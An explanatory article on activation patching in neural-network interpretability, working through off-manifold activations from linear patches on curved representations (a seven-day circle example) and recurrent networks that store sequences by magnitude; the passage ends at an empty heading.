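# Off-Manifold Activations from Linear Patching of Curved Representations

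## Variables, subspaces and patches in a neural network

Activation patching is a method in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher runs a network on an input, overwrites part of its internal state midway, and lets the computation finish. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the researcher takes this as evidence that the overwritten part stored a certain quantity and that the network was using it. Many of these experiments overwrite a flat slice of the internal state (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). If the network stores the quantity along a curve, overwriting a flat slice can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, which makes the output hard to interpret.

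A network computes in layers, and its internal state consists of activations. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position for one input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the text, so a model processing "Paris is in the continent of" has a separate activation for each token at each layer. In Llama2-7B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A natural activation is one that an ordinary input produces when nobody intervenes.

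### What it takes to represent a variable

A variable is a quantity the network may keep track of, such as the continent of a city or the number of objects in a picture. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes four senses in which a network can "represent" a variable. An internal state may carry information about the variable, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and the later stages may actually use it. A state can meet the first three conditions and fail the last. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates how a representation forms (from input to activation) from whether the network uses it (from activation to output).

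Probes provide evidence about whether a network forms a variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. A linear probe does this with weighted sums of the activation's entries. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations. But the probe is separate from the network, and its accuracy does not depend on what the network does afterwards. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called this disconnect a main limitation of the method.

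In a trained network, a variable can be decodable from part of an activation without that part affecting the output, and the reverse can also happen. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. In the final layers, probes on the parts of the activation belonging to individual shapes could read off the total count more than 90% of the time, but replacing those parts with their counterparts from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same kind of replacement changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is a small network on a toy task, with 20 pairs of images, but a few clear cases are enough to show that both mismatches can occur.

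Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it, because analysing a probe more closely is not enough. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for truthfulness into simpler components and found that the components best aligned with the probe's direction were often not the ones that changed the model's behaviour. Selecting components by how active they were, as well as by their alignment, flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

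### Three ways to overwrite an activation

A patch usually needs two inputs. The researcher alters the model's run on one input, the base, using a value from its run on the other, the source. In an example from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind, the base is "Paris is in the continent of", which the model should complete with "Europe", and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". The hypothesis is that some part of the activation at a chosen layer and position stores the city's continent.

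The bluntest test is the whole-vector patch, which replaces the entire base activation at that site:

h' = h_source

If the model now answers "Asia", the site held the information the model needed about the city's continent. The site may also have held other information, such as the city's country, language and time zone, and the patch copies Tokyo's values for those too.

A linear patch replaces only one component:

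h' = (I − P) h_base + P h_source

P is an orthogonal projection matrix, which returns the part of a vector that lies in a chosen linear subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin). I is the identity matrix, so I − P returns the rest of the vector. The patched activation has Tokyo's component inside the subspace and Paris's component everywhere else. If the subspace encodes only the continent, the patch should change "Europe" to "Asia", but the prompt "People in Paris speak" should still give "French" under the same patch. Setting P = I gives the whole-vector patch, and choosing one of the original axes as the subspace swaps a single neuron.

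The last of the three, the shift, needs no source input at the time of the intervention:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is fixed in advance, and the number α sets how far to move. A common choice for v is a difference of class means, such as the average activation for Asian cities minus the average for European ones. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used such a shift to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model started a new line. A shift moves every base activation by the same amount in the same direction, whereas a linear patch moves each one by P(h_source − h_base), which depends on both inputs.

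### How DAS learns the subspace

Researchers rarely know in advance which subspace to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns it from examples. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k. DAS then learns a rotation R, which re-expresses the activation along new axes, and reserves k of these axes for the variable. To patch, it rotates both activations, copies the k reserved coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. Lee and colleagues write the operation as

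h' = Rᵀ[(I − Π) R h_base + Π R h_source]

where Π keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to zero. Multiplying this out gives the linear patch above with P = RᵀΠR, so learning R amounts to learning P.

The training signal comes from the researcher's hypothesis, written as a small causal model where the city determines the continent and the continent determines the answer. If the model's input is Paris but its continent variable is set to Tokyo's value, it returns "Asia". DAS patches the real network and adjusts R by gradient descent to raise the probability the network gives to "Asia", while the network's weights stay frozen. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts, so the Paris–Tokyo pair counts as a success only if the answer is "Asia". Huang and colleagues call this the Cause score and add an Isolate score,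 the share of patches that leave other attributes unchanged, as when "People in Paris speak" still yields "French".

Geiger and colleagues include a toy network small enough to check by hand, and it shows why the choice of subspace matters. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the bits after a 20-degree rotation:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

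h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing only the first bit should make the output "true". Copying h₁ from the source gives the hidden state (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is below the threshold, so the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum of 1.88 makes the output "true". The network therefore stored and used the first bit, even though the first patch failed to change the output. That patch created a hidden state that none of the four possible inputs produces, while the second created exactly the natural activation for (1, 1).

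Scores are less clear-cut in larger networks. In another benchmark, *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. With "17+25=" as base and "30+47=" as source, patching the carry from 1 to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the additions right, but DAS reached an interchange accuracy of only 65% at the best layer and 54% on average. Perhaps the model does not use a carry, or perhaps it stores one in a form that a linear patch cannot swap cleanly; we cannot tell which from the score alone.

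High interchange accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because DAS can raise it even in a network that has learned nothing, if the hidden layer gives it enough room to search. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, it could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

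### Straight and curved representations

Linear patches and shifts fit the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every feature has its own direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. They cite several findings against the strong form, including [days and months that lie on circles](Patching) in language models and numbers that lie on spirals. The weak form is harder to test because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues recommend stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, which seems to be the only version an experiment could refute.

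A representation is curved when the natural activations trace out a curve as the variable changes. The variable's manifold is the curve or surface that these activations lie on or near, and an activation away from it is off-manifold. A linear probe can predict a variable accurately even when its representation is curved, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Similarly, you can tell which step of a spiral staircase a person is standing on from the step's height alone, but moving the person straight up by a metre will usually leave them off the staircase.

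The word "linear" has two senses, which cause much of the confusion here. Suppose a network stores a compass bearing θ as the point (r cos θ, r sin θ) on a circle of radius r. This representation is linear in the sense that the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a linear patch with k = 2 can hold all of it. It is non-linear in the sense that no single direction carries the bearing. The coordinate along a direction at angle φ is r cos(θ − φ), which is the same for bearings equally far to either side of φ. For example, when φ = 0, bearings of 45° and 315° both give 0.71r. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction about the circles it reports, which are linear because a low-dimensional subspace contains them and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

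Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separate the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add and scale as vectors do. They treat the second claim as more fundamental, and a circle can satisfy it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) builds on a similar picture, in which an activation is a sum of points from many nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are straight. Researchers still dispute whether circles count against the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles like the one for the months can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features.

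The effect of a patch depends on whether the subspace contains the whole curve. If it does, and the rest of the activation varies independently, the patch replaces one point on the curve with another. If the subspace contains only some of the dimensions the curve spans, the patch combines some coordinates of one point with the remaining coordinates of another. This can happen even when a linear probe performs well, because, as *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) points out, classes arranged along a curve can still be linearly separable.

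### The assumption behind a patch

Researchers who treat a patch as evidence of how a network ordinarily works assume that the network could naturally produce the patched activation. Proponents have presented the use of natural activations as a strength of the method. Huang and colleagues observe that most conceivable interventions set activations to values that no input produces, so they recommend taking values from a source input. Mueller and colleagues repeat the argument, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise describe such interventions as limited to values that actual inputs produce.

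A whole-vector patch gives the patched site a vector that the source input produced, although the activations around it still come from the base. A linear patch combines P h_source, which comes from the source input, with (I − P) h_base, which comes from the base input, but there may be no input that produces both at once. With a shift, there may be no input that produces even one of the components, especially when α is large.

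In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping individual coordinates between activations will, given enough pairs, produce points off the manifold unless the manifold is a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also tested several methods in language models, including shifts along mean differences and a variant of DAS, and found that the patched activations were further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. This doesn't necessarily invalidate an experiment, because a displacement within the null space (the directions that don't affect the later computation) doesn't change the output.

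When the displacement does affect the later computation, it can mislead in two ways. The output may stay put or change to something wrong, and the researcher concludes that the network does not use the variable, when on natural inputs it does. This is what copying h₁ would have suggested about the first bit in the toy network. Or the output may change exactly as predicted, but through a route that ordinary inputs leave idle, as when a patch sets *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023)

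A subspace patch can succeed by pushing a network's "dormant" directions, which have little or no effect on natural inputs, to values outside their usual range. A researcher then accepts the success as evidence for a mechanism that the network does not ordinarily use.

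## Swapping one coordinate of a seven-day circle

A circle is about the simplest curved representation, and seven points are few enough to check every possible patch with a calculator. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each next day 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees further round. A day at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ).

| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
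|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Suppose also that the later layers output whichever day is nearest in angle to the activation. All seven days are equally far from the centre, so this gives the same answer as taking the dot product of the activation with each day's point and picking the day with the highest result, which is roughly how a language model's last layer selects a word. So we know from the start that this network represents and uses the day.

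### Patching the horizontal coordinate

Now take a linear patch with a one-dimensional subspace, the horizontal axis. The patched activation has the source's horizontal coordinate and the base's vertical one:

h' = (cos θ_source, sin θ_base)

With Monday as the base and Wednesday as the source, the result is (−0.22, 0), which is close to the centre of the circle, at radius 0.22. Its angle is 180 degrees, halfway between Thursday and Friday, so the readout is a tie between two days that were not inputs. Patching Monday into Wednesday instead gives (1.00, 0.97), which is well outside the circle, at radius 1.40. Its angle is 44.3 degrees, and the readout is Tuesday.

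The table gives the readout for each of the 42 ordered pairs of different days. Readouts that match the source day are in bold.

| Base ↓ Source → | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | – | Mon | Thu/Fri | Thu/Fri | Thu/Fri | Thu/Fri | Mon |
| Tue | Tue | – | **Wed** | **Thu** | Thu | Wed | Tue |
| Wed | Tue | **Tue** | – | **Thu** | Thu | Wed | Tue |
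| Thu | **Mon** | **Tue** | **Wed** | – | Thu | Wed | Tue |
| Fri | **Mon** | Sun | Sat | Fri | – | **Sat** | **Sun** |
| Sat | Sun | Sun | Sat | Fri | **Fri** | – | **Sun** |
| Sun | Sun | Sun | Sat | Fri | **Fri** | **Sat** | – |

The squared radius of the patched point is cos² θ_source + sin² θ_base, which equals 1 only if the two cosines have the same absolute value. Among these seven days, that happens only for the mirror pairs Tuesday and Sunday, Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The two days in each pair have the same horizontal coordinate, so the 6 swaps within pairs leave the base point unchanged. The other 36 swaps move it off the circle, to radii from 0.22 to 1.40.

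The readout returns the source day in 14 of the 42 cases, an interchange accuracy of 33%. It returns a third day in another 14 and the base day in 10. The remaining 4 are ties, which count as misses; always breaking them towards Thursday would raise the number of correct cases to 15. The network uses the day perfectly, and the low score comes entirely from the patch. A researcher who saw only the 33% might reasonably conclude instead that the direction carries a weak trace of the day, or that the network only partly uses the variable.

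The patch keeps the base's vertical coordinate, so the patched point can't move between the upper half of the circle (Tuesday to Thursday) and the lower half (Friday to Sunday). The patch succeeds in all 12 swaps within a half, fails in all 18 swaps between halves, and succeeds in 2 of the 12 swaps that involve Monday. Testing only Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would therefore give an accuracy of 100%.

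All 14 successes are also off the circle. For example, patching Tuesday into Thursday gives (0.62, 0.43), at radius 0.76, and the readout gives Tuesday because it doesn't depend on the radius. A patch can therefore succeed off the manifold. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) describes a trained network in which patches that ignore the curve still have selective effects. A different readout that agreed with this one at the seven natural points could give different answers at the other 21 places where the patches land.

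The counts depend on the axis. Patching the vertical coordinate instead puts the 6 mirror pairs exactly on the source day, but the other 36 swaps still leave the circle, and the number of correct readouts falls to 10 of 42. If we tilt the original axis by 5 degrees, no two days share a coordinate and all 42 swaps leave the circle, though the readout still gives the source day in 14 of them. Only patching both coordinates works in general. It replaces the base's point with the source's point, which is a natural activation, and the readout is correct for all 42 swaps.

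### Adding a fixed vector

Shifts have a similar problem. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday exactly, so it looks like a "next day" vector. Adding it to Wednesday gives (−0.60, 1.76), at radius 1.86 and an angle of 108.8 degrees, and the nearest day is still Wednesday.

In the readout, the same vector moves Tuesday to Wednesday and Sunday to Monday, but it leaves Thursday at Thursday and moves Friday and Saturday back a day. Only the shift from Monday ends on the circle. The results differ because "one day later" is a rotation here, and the direction of a small rotation depends on where it starts. It points up near Monday and down near Thursday.

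No other single vector would fix this. If adding a non-zero vector v to any natural activation always gave another natural activation, then adding it repeatedly would too, and the natural activations would extend to infinity. So if the natural activations are bounded, any non-zero shift must take at least one of them off the manifold. Researchers can avoid the problem at the endpoints by choosing a different vector for each base, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. In the seven-day case, Wednesday plus the vector from Wednesday to Thursday is Thursday.

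Smaller steps along that vector still leave the circle. The straight midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), at radius 0.22. Its angle of 77.1 degrees is sensible, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its small radius shrinks the scores from a dot-product readout. At a natural point, the correct day scores 1.00 and its neighbours 0.62. At this midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday tie for the highest score at 0.20. If the network turned these scores into probabilities, they would be much closer to even than at a natural point.

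The days also take up unequal shares of the straight line. Along the arc from Monday to Thursday, the readout would be Tuesday for a third of the way and Wednesday for another third. Along the straight line, it is Monday for the first 36%, Tuesday and then Wednesday for the middle 29%, and Thursday for the last 36%. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that straight paths between weekdays in a language model also cut through the interior of the loop.

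An activation on the circle can still be unnatural, because the only natural points in this example are the seven days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that real weekday activations are similarly concentrated in seven clusters, 44 to 60 degrees apart, with little between them.

### When every swap stays natural

The horizontal patch fails because it combines coordinates that never occur together. To turn this into an exact condition for any linear patch, let M be the set of natural activations and let P be the projection onto the patched subspace. Each activation h in M splits into an inside part, Ph, and an outside part, (I − P)h.

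Suppose every swap between natural activations gives another natural activation. Take any inside part u that occurs in M and any outside part w that occurs in M. Some natural activation has u as its inside part, and some natural activation, perhaps a different one, has w as its outside part. Using the first as the source and the second as the base, the patch gives u + w, which must be in M by assumption. So every inside part occurs with every outside part. The reverse is immediate: if all combinations occur naturally, no swap can produce a new one. Every swap stays among the natural activations exactly when M is the product of its two projections,

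M = {u + w : u in P(M), w in (I − P)(M)}.

The seven days have four different horizontal coordinates and seven different vertical ones, which combine to form a grid of 28 points. Only 7 of these points are days, and the 36 off-circle swaps land on the other 21. No rotation of the axis can make every swap land on a day, because the seven days would then have to fill the whole grid. Since 7 is prime, that grid would have a single row or column, and the days would lie on a straight line instead of a circle.

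Statisticians know this problem from permutation importance, which measures how much a model relies on one column of a dataset by shuffling that column and checking how much worse the model's predictions get. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives an example in which the data lie close to a diagonal but the shuffled points fill the square, including corners where the model had no training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that shuffling can create children who are retired, or people who finished high school before they were born. A retired child's age and employment status are each ordinary values, just as −0.22 and 0 are each ordinary coordinates for a day.

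Grant and colleagues prove a version of this for activations. In their main proposition, a filled disc of radius r contains all the activations for one class, and a patch combines the first coordinate of one member of the class (the source) with the second coordinate of another (the base). If the source is at the far right of the disc, at (r, 0) measured from the centre, and the base is at the top, at (0, r), the patched point is (r, r). This point is outside the disc, because its distance from the centre is √2 times the radius. On the seven-day circle, the largest distance is 1.40 times the radius, slightly less than √2, because no day is exactly at the top.

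Of the 36 swaps that leave the seven-day circle, 18 land inside it. If the natural activations filled the disc, these 18 swaps would produce natural activations.

In an appendix, Grant and colleagues prove in general that, for patches along the original axes, a set is closed under swapping any choice of coordinates if and only if it is the product of its projections onto the individual axes. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with its sides along the axes. Convexity is needed because the four corners of a square lined up with the axes are also closed under swapping but are not a box.

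Whether a set is a product depends on the axes. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) describes the same condition as a rectangular range of values, and shows that mixing the coordinates at the boundary generally destroys the rectangular shape. In the toy network of Geiger and colleagues, two bits are rotated by 20 degrees. Along the rotated axes, the four hidden states form a two-by-two grid, so every swap is natural. Along the original neurons, each coordinate takes four different values, so the product has 16 points instead of 4. DAS can find the rotated axes in that network, but no axes make the seven days a product.

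Engels and colleagues use a related test to decide whether a feature is really multi-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and translation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Independence is stricter than the product condition because it also determines how often each combination occurs. A feature that fails the product condition along every axis therefore cannot be split into independent parts.

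The product condition guarantees that the patched activation is natural, but not that it is the right one. If the four seasons are at the corners of a square, with spring at (1, 1), summer at (−1, 1), autumn at (−1, −1) and winter at (1, −1), swapping the horizontal coordinate always gives a season. But with spring as the base and autumn as the source, it gives summer. Of the 12 ordered pairs, the patch returns the source in 4, leaves the base unchanged in 4, and returns a third season in 4. Checking that patched activations look natural would not reveal these errors.

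### Three ways of leaving the manifold

The horizontal patch moved the activation off the circle because it replaced only one of the two dimensions in the day variable's span, which is the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. Researchers can easily make this mistake because they usually choose how many dimensions to patch before they know how many the variable occupies. Patching a larger subspace that includes both dimensions fixes the problem.

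A patch that replaces both circle coordinates can still move an activation off the manifold if the unpatched part also varies with the day. For example, the seven-day network could have a third coordinate that marks whether the office is closed, which happens only at weekends. Patching only the circle coordinates from a Saturday into a weekday activation then combines Saturday with an open office. Of the 42 swaps, 20 are between a weekday and a weekend day, and each of these creates a combination that no input produces.

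Correlation between the two factors is harmless as long as every combination of their values occurs. If the office sometimes closed on each weekday for a holiday, and sometimes opened on Saturdays and Sundays, all 14 combinations would occur and every swap would be natural, even though the office would still usually be closed at weekends. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) likewise replaces the assumption that underlying factors are independent with the weaker one that every combination of their values is possible.

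Whether the 20 unnatural swaps affect the output depends on what the later layers do. If they compute the day from its angle and ignore the third coordinate, the result will be correct every time. Grant and colleagues construct another harmless case, in which two stored variables vary together but the later computation uses only the sign of one of them. Swapping that variable between inputs where it has the same sign produces a pair of values that never occurred together, but the output doesn't change. If the later layers instead use both the day and the office coordinate to answer "Can I collect my parcel today?", the patched activation represents a Saturday with the office open, and the output may be poor evidence of how they handle ordinary Saturdays.

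Adding the office coordinate to the patch makes every swap natural again, but it also confounds two possible causes. If the answer changes, the change might come from the day or from the office being closed.

The third way is to follow a straight line or add a fixed vector and end up at a point where there are no natural activations. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is such a point, even though it lies in the plane that contains the entire circle. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Wednesday also leads to one. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports the same effect in a language model's predictions of numbers, where a straight shift towards a higher mean made the predicted distribution much too wide along the way. Enlarging the subspace doesn't help, because the shift doesn't take its value from a source input.

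### Why curvature alone does not spoil a patch

Suppose the patched subspace contains the variable's whole curve, C, and the rest of the activation can take any value in a set R alongside any point on C. Then the natural activations are the product of C and R. A swap combines a point of C from the source with a point of R from the base, and that combination already occurs naturally. This is true whether C is a circle, a spiral or a knot, because a patch replaces one point on the curve with another without passing through the points between them.

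Anthropic notes that features can combine by addition if the manifold is orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal, to the other features. A patch can then replace the day's part of the sum without changing the rest.

In a real network, it may be hard to capture the whole span. Swapping the six main dimensions of Gurnee and colleagues' character-count curve would replace most of it, but the last 5% of the variance would still come from the base and depend on the count. Whether that matters depends on the later computation, so it can't be judged from the variance alone. Anthropic warns that a manifold's smaller components, which are easy to dismiss as noise, may be essential to its geometry.

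A full-span patch can also carry too much. In Anthropic's account of linear features, moving a point directly away from the origin keeps its meaning and raises its intensity. Suppose the seven-day network used this to store how confident it is, with the day as the angle and the confidence as the radius, and that every day can occur at every confidence. Swapping the plane always gives a natural activation and always gives the source's day, but it copies the source's confidence as well. Swapping one coordinate disturbs both. To change the day and keep the confidence, we would have to take the source's direction and the base's length:

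h' = ‖h_base‖ · h_source / ‖h_source‖

This is easy to compute and stays on the manifold, but it isn't a linear patch. The natural activations are a product of angles and radii, and no straight axes in the plane can separate angle from radius.

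## A recurrent network that stores a sequence by magnitude

In the last example, a vector's length encoded an invented confidence value. Small recurrent networks trained to memorise a sequence can use length to encode the order of the tokens, which they need for the task. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that linear patches on these networks failed almost completely, even though the networks stored and used the tokens.

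A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single activation, the hidden state, which it updates after each token. In the repeat task, it reads up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a special token marks the end of the input, the network has to output the same tokens in the same order. It does this autoregressively, receiving each token it outputs as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with between 48 and 1,024 units on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 others, counting an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right. The 48-unit networks scored 95%, the 64-unit networks 97%, and all the larger ones 100%.

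The variables are the tokens at each position. When the network starts to answer, the hidden state is its only record of the input, so it must encode the tokens, but we don't know in what format.

### How gates set the scale

The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the hidden state like this:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is a candidate state computed from the current token and the previous state, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate z_t holds a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, where 1 overwrites the unit's old value and 0 keeps it.

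Gates can keep the tokens apart in two ways. They can close for some units just after the first token, for others just after the second, and so on, so that each group of units holds a different token. Csordás and colleagues saw this pattern in a 1,024-unit network. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so every token entered the same units, each at a smaller scale than the one before.

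For example, suppose the gates are fully open for the first token and 29% open for the second, and ignore the candidate's dependence on the earlier state. The hidden state is then 0.71 times the first token's vector plus 0.29 times the second's, so the second token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the first. If the gates stayed half open, each new token would halve the contributions of the earlier ones, and the latest token's contribution would be the largest.

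Csordás and colleagues call this format an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off layers. The first token makes the largest contribution to the hidden state, so the output layer picks it. The network then receives that token as input and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the second token's contribution as the largest.

### Two tokens on one line

The smallest version of this code uses one unit and two symbols, A = +1 and B = −1. If the first position has scale 1 and the second has scale 0.4, the hidden state is h = x₁ + 0.4x₂.

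| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| AA | 1.4 |
| AB | 0.6 |
| BA | −0.6 |
| BB | −1.4 |

The readout is A for a positive number and B for a negative one. For AB, the state 0.6 gives A, and subtracting 1 leaves −0.4, which gives B. Longer sequences also work if each scale is less than half the previous one, because the later tokens combined can't outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues trained five copies of a larger toy model with the same ratio of 0.4, and all five repeated their sequences perfectly.

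A linear patch cannot change only the second token when the base and source differ in both. With AB as the base and BA as the source, the result should be AA, whose state is 1.4. But the state lies on a line, which has only two linear subspaces, the whole line and the origin. Patching the whole line gives −0.6, which is BA, and patching the origin leaves the state at 0.6, which is AB. Both patches also fail on the other three ordered pairs that differ in both tokens. Decimal numbers have the same problem, since 47 stores two digits at one point on the number line and no direction along the line encodes only the units digit.

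We can still edit the second token if we know its scale. To replace B with A, we add 0.4 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.8, which moves 0.6 to 1.4. This kind of edit works for all four pairs.

Adding units doesn't help the linear patch if every unit uses the same scales. Let a and b be the vectors for the base's two tokens, a′ and b′ the vectors for the source's, and s₁ and s₂ the two scales. A linear patch gives

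h′ = h_base + P[s₁(a′ − a) + s₂(b′ − b)]

and the correct result is h_base + s₂(b′ − b). When a′ = a, the patch is exact only if P leaves b′ − b unchanged. If this holds for every pair of tokens, P also leaves a′ − a unchanged, so it copies the first token as well. A trained network may escape this argument to some extent, because its units can have different scales and its readout tolerates small errors.

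### Three hypotheses about the format

Before proposing the onion idea, Csordás and colleagues supposed that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a variant of DAS that assigned each rotated axis to one position or to none, so positions could have different numbers of axes. For example, if the base is QLRN and the source is KSMT, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from source to base should make the network output KLMN. The intervention worked in networks with 512 and 1,024 units but almost never in those with 128 or fewer.

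They next supposed that the network stores pairs of adjacent tokens. During repetition, it could then look up the pair that begins with the token it has just output and output the second token in that pair. A repeated token would make this lookup ambiguous, so the network would need something more. Changing one token means replacing both pairs that contain it, so the source had to match the base at the neighbouring positions. Pair patches worked well at 256 units and about half the time at 128, but they also failed at 48 and 64.

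The 64-unit networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly, yet both linear hypotheses had failed on them. The hidden state had to hold the tokens, because the networks had no other way to solve the task. Csordás and colleagues concluded that they had assumed the wrong format and inspected the gates, which led them to the idea that the tokens were stored by scale.

Their scale-based intervention replaces the token at position j by adding a vector:

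h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

The vectors e represent the old and new tokens, and s_j sets the scale for position j, mainly through the exponential term γ^j. The method learns the token vectors and the scaling terms g, γ, β and b from examples while the network stays frozen. The method is a shift, but the added vector depends on the position and both tokens. It needs no source input.

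The scores below are averages over five networks of each size.

| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear patch, single positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear patch, adjacent pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale-based intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

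The rows aren't entirely comparable, because the single-position test chose each position with probability one half and so often changed several tokens at once, while the other two tests changed one token at a time. This difference may explain part of the gap between single-position patches and the scale-based intervention, but it can't explain the gap between 0.01 and 0.87 in the 64-unit networks, because both of those tests changed a single token.

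The bottom row is harder to interpret because the scale-based intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have a linear subspace for each position. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention works on the largest networks because the gates in all the networks start open and close in sequence. The intervention can roughly imitate gates that close sharply by giving different units different rates of decay. The case for onion codes in the small networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear patches and the pattern of the gates, as well as on the scores of 0.83 and 0.87.

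### Could the method be at fault?

A search for subspaces might fail only because the search was poor, especially in a small network. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received a blank token at each step of the repetition instead of their own last output. These networks could not decode an onion representation in the same way, because their input did not identify the token to subtract.

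At 64 units, the control networks solved the task perfectly and pair patches on them scored 0.95, so DAS can find linear subspaces in a network of that size when they exist. Single-position patches scored 0.37 at 64 units and 1.00 at 128. The scale-based intervention scored 0.41 on the 64-unit controls, less than half its score on the ordinary networks, so it isn't flexible enough to succeed on every small network.

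The control is much weaker at 48 units, where pair patches scored 0.18 and the networks solved only 88% of sequences. DAS did not work well on any 48-unit network, so we can't rule out a weakness in the search at that size.

In another control, Csordás and colleagues fixed both γ and β at 1, which stops the scale from decaying with position. The intervention's accuracy fell to 21%, so it needs suitable scales as well as good token vectors.

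Lack of room can't fully explain why onion codes arise, because the 64-unit blank-token controls did well with linear subspaces for pairs. An onion code does need fewer directions. It uses only 30, at different scales, whereas a separate direction for each of 30 symbols in nine positions makes 270 (the paper says 300), which is a lot to tell apart in 64 dimensions. Feeding the outputs back makes peeling possible, and training then seems to favour it in small networks. Peeling may help at 48 units, where the ordinary networks scored 95% and the controls 88%, although the controls varied a lot between runs.

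### Probes fail too

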